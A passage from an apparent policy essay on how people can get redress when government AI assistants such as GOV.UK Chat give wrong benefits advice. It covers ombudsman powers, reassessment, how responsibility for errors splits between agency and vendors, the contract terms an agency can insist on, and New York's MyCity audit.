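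An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can deal with bad advice even when it was lawful, and is free to use. That suits the second jobseeker, who has no decision to appeal against. However, the British Parliamentary Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy, and needs a complaint made through an MP. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can open an investigation without a complaint. British law should allow the same for automated systems, since the people who most need an investigation often don't know they have anything to complain about.

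A sensible arrangement would require the agency to start the reassessment and an ombudsman or auditor to check its definition of the fault and a sample of the cases it excluded. Class actions would remain available if the agency refused to act or denied breaking the law.

### Responsibility between agency and vendor

Several organisations may have contributed to one wrong answer. For GOV.UK Chat, departments write the guidance, the Government Digital Service runs the search and writes the prompt, Anthropic supplies the language model, and Amazon hosts it. The Government Digital Service has warned departments that the chat can only be as good as the content they publish.

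| Cause of a wrong answer | Who should fix it | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A guidance page is out of date | The department that wrote it | That department |
| The search misses the right page | The team running the assistant | The government |
| The model misreads a correct passage | The same team, by changing the prompt, the checks or the model | The government, with a contribution if the model fell below an agreed standard |
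| A supplier changes its service without the notice it promised | The supplier | The supplier |

Claimants should not have to deal with any of this and should be able to get a correction from the department that pays their benefit. The government chose the suppliers and published the assistant, so it should repay people first and settle who bears the cost afterwards.

How much it can recover will depend on the contract. Suppliers of commercial models usually disclaim accuracy and cap their liability, so an agency should expect to bear most of the loss itself and set money aside for it. It can still insist on terms that make correction possible:

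- full access to the logs, in a usable format, including after the contract ends
- prompt warning of faults that the supplier discovers, including through other customers
- enough notice before a model retires to rerun disputed cases on it
- permission to show claimants, auditors and courts the material they need
- help with reassessment, at the supplier's expense if it caused the fault
- a definition of accuracy that fixes the denominator and the treatment of partial and missing answers

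The last term would have prevented much of the argument in New York. The wider MyCity programme, which also included a childcare portal, suggests that the other terms may be hard to enforce. The New York City Comptroller counted about 50 vendors, more than 120 agreements and over $100 million in spending. The city paid one consultancy $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates, but couldn't show the auditors that it had received any of them. The city disputed this criticism and said it had never expected a final project plan. An agency that can't establish what a vendor delivered will struggle to prove that the vendor caused a wrong answer.
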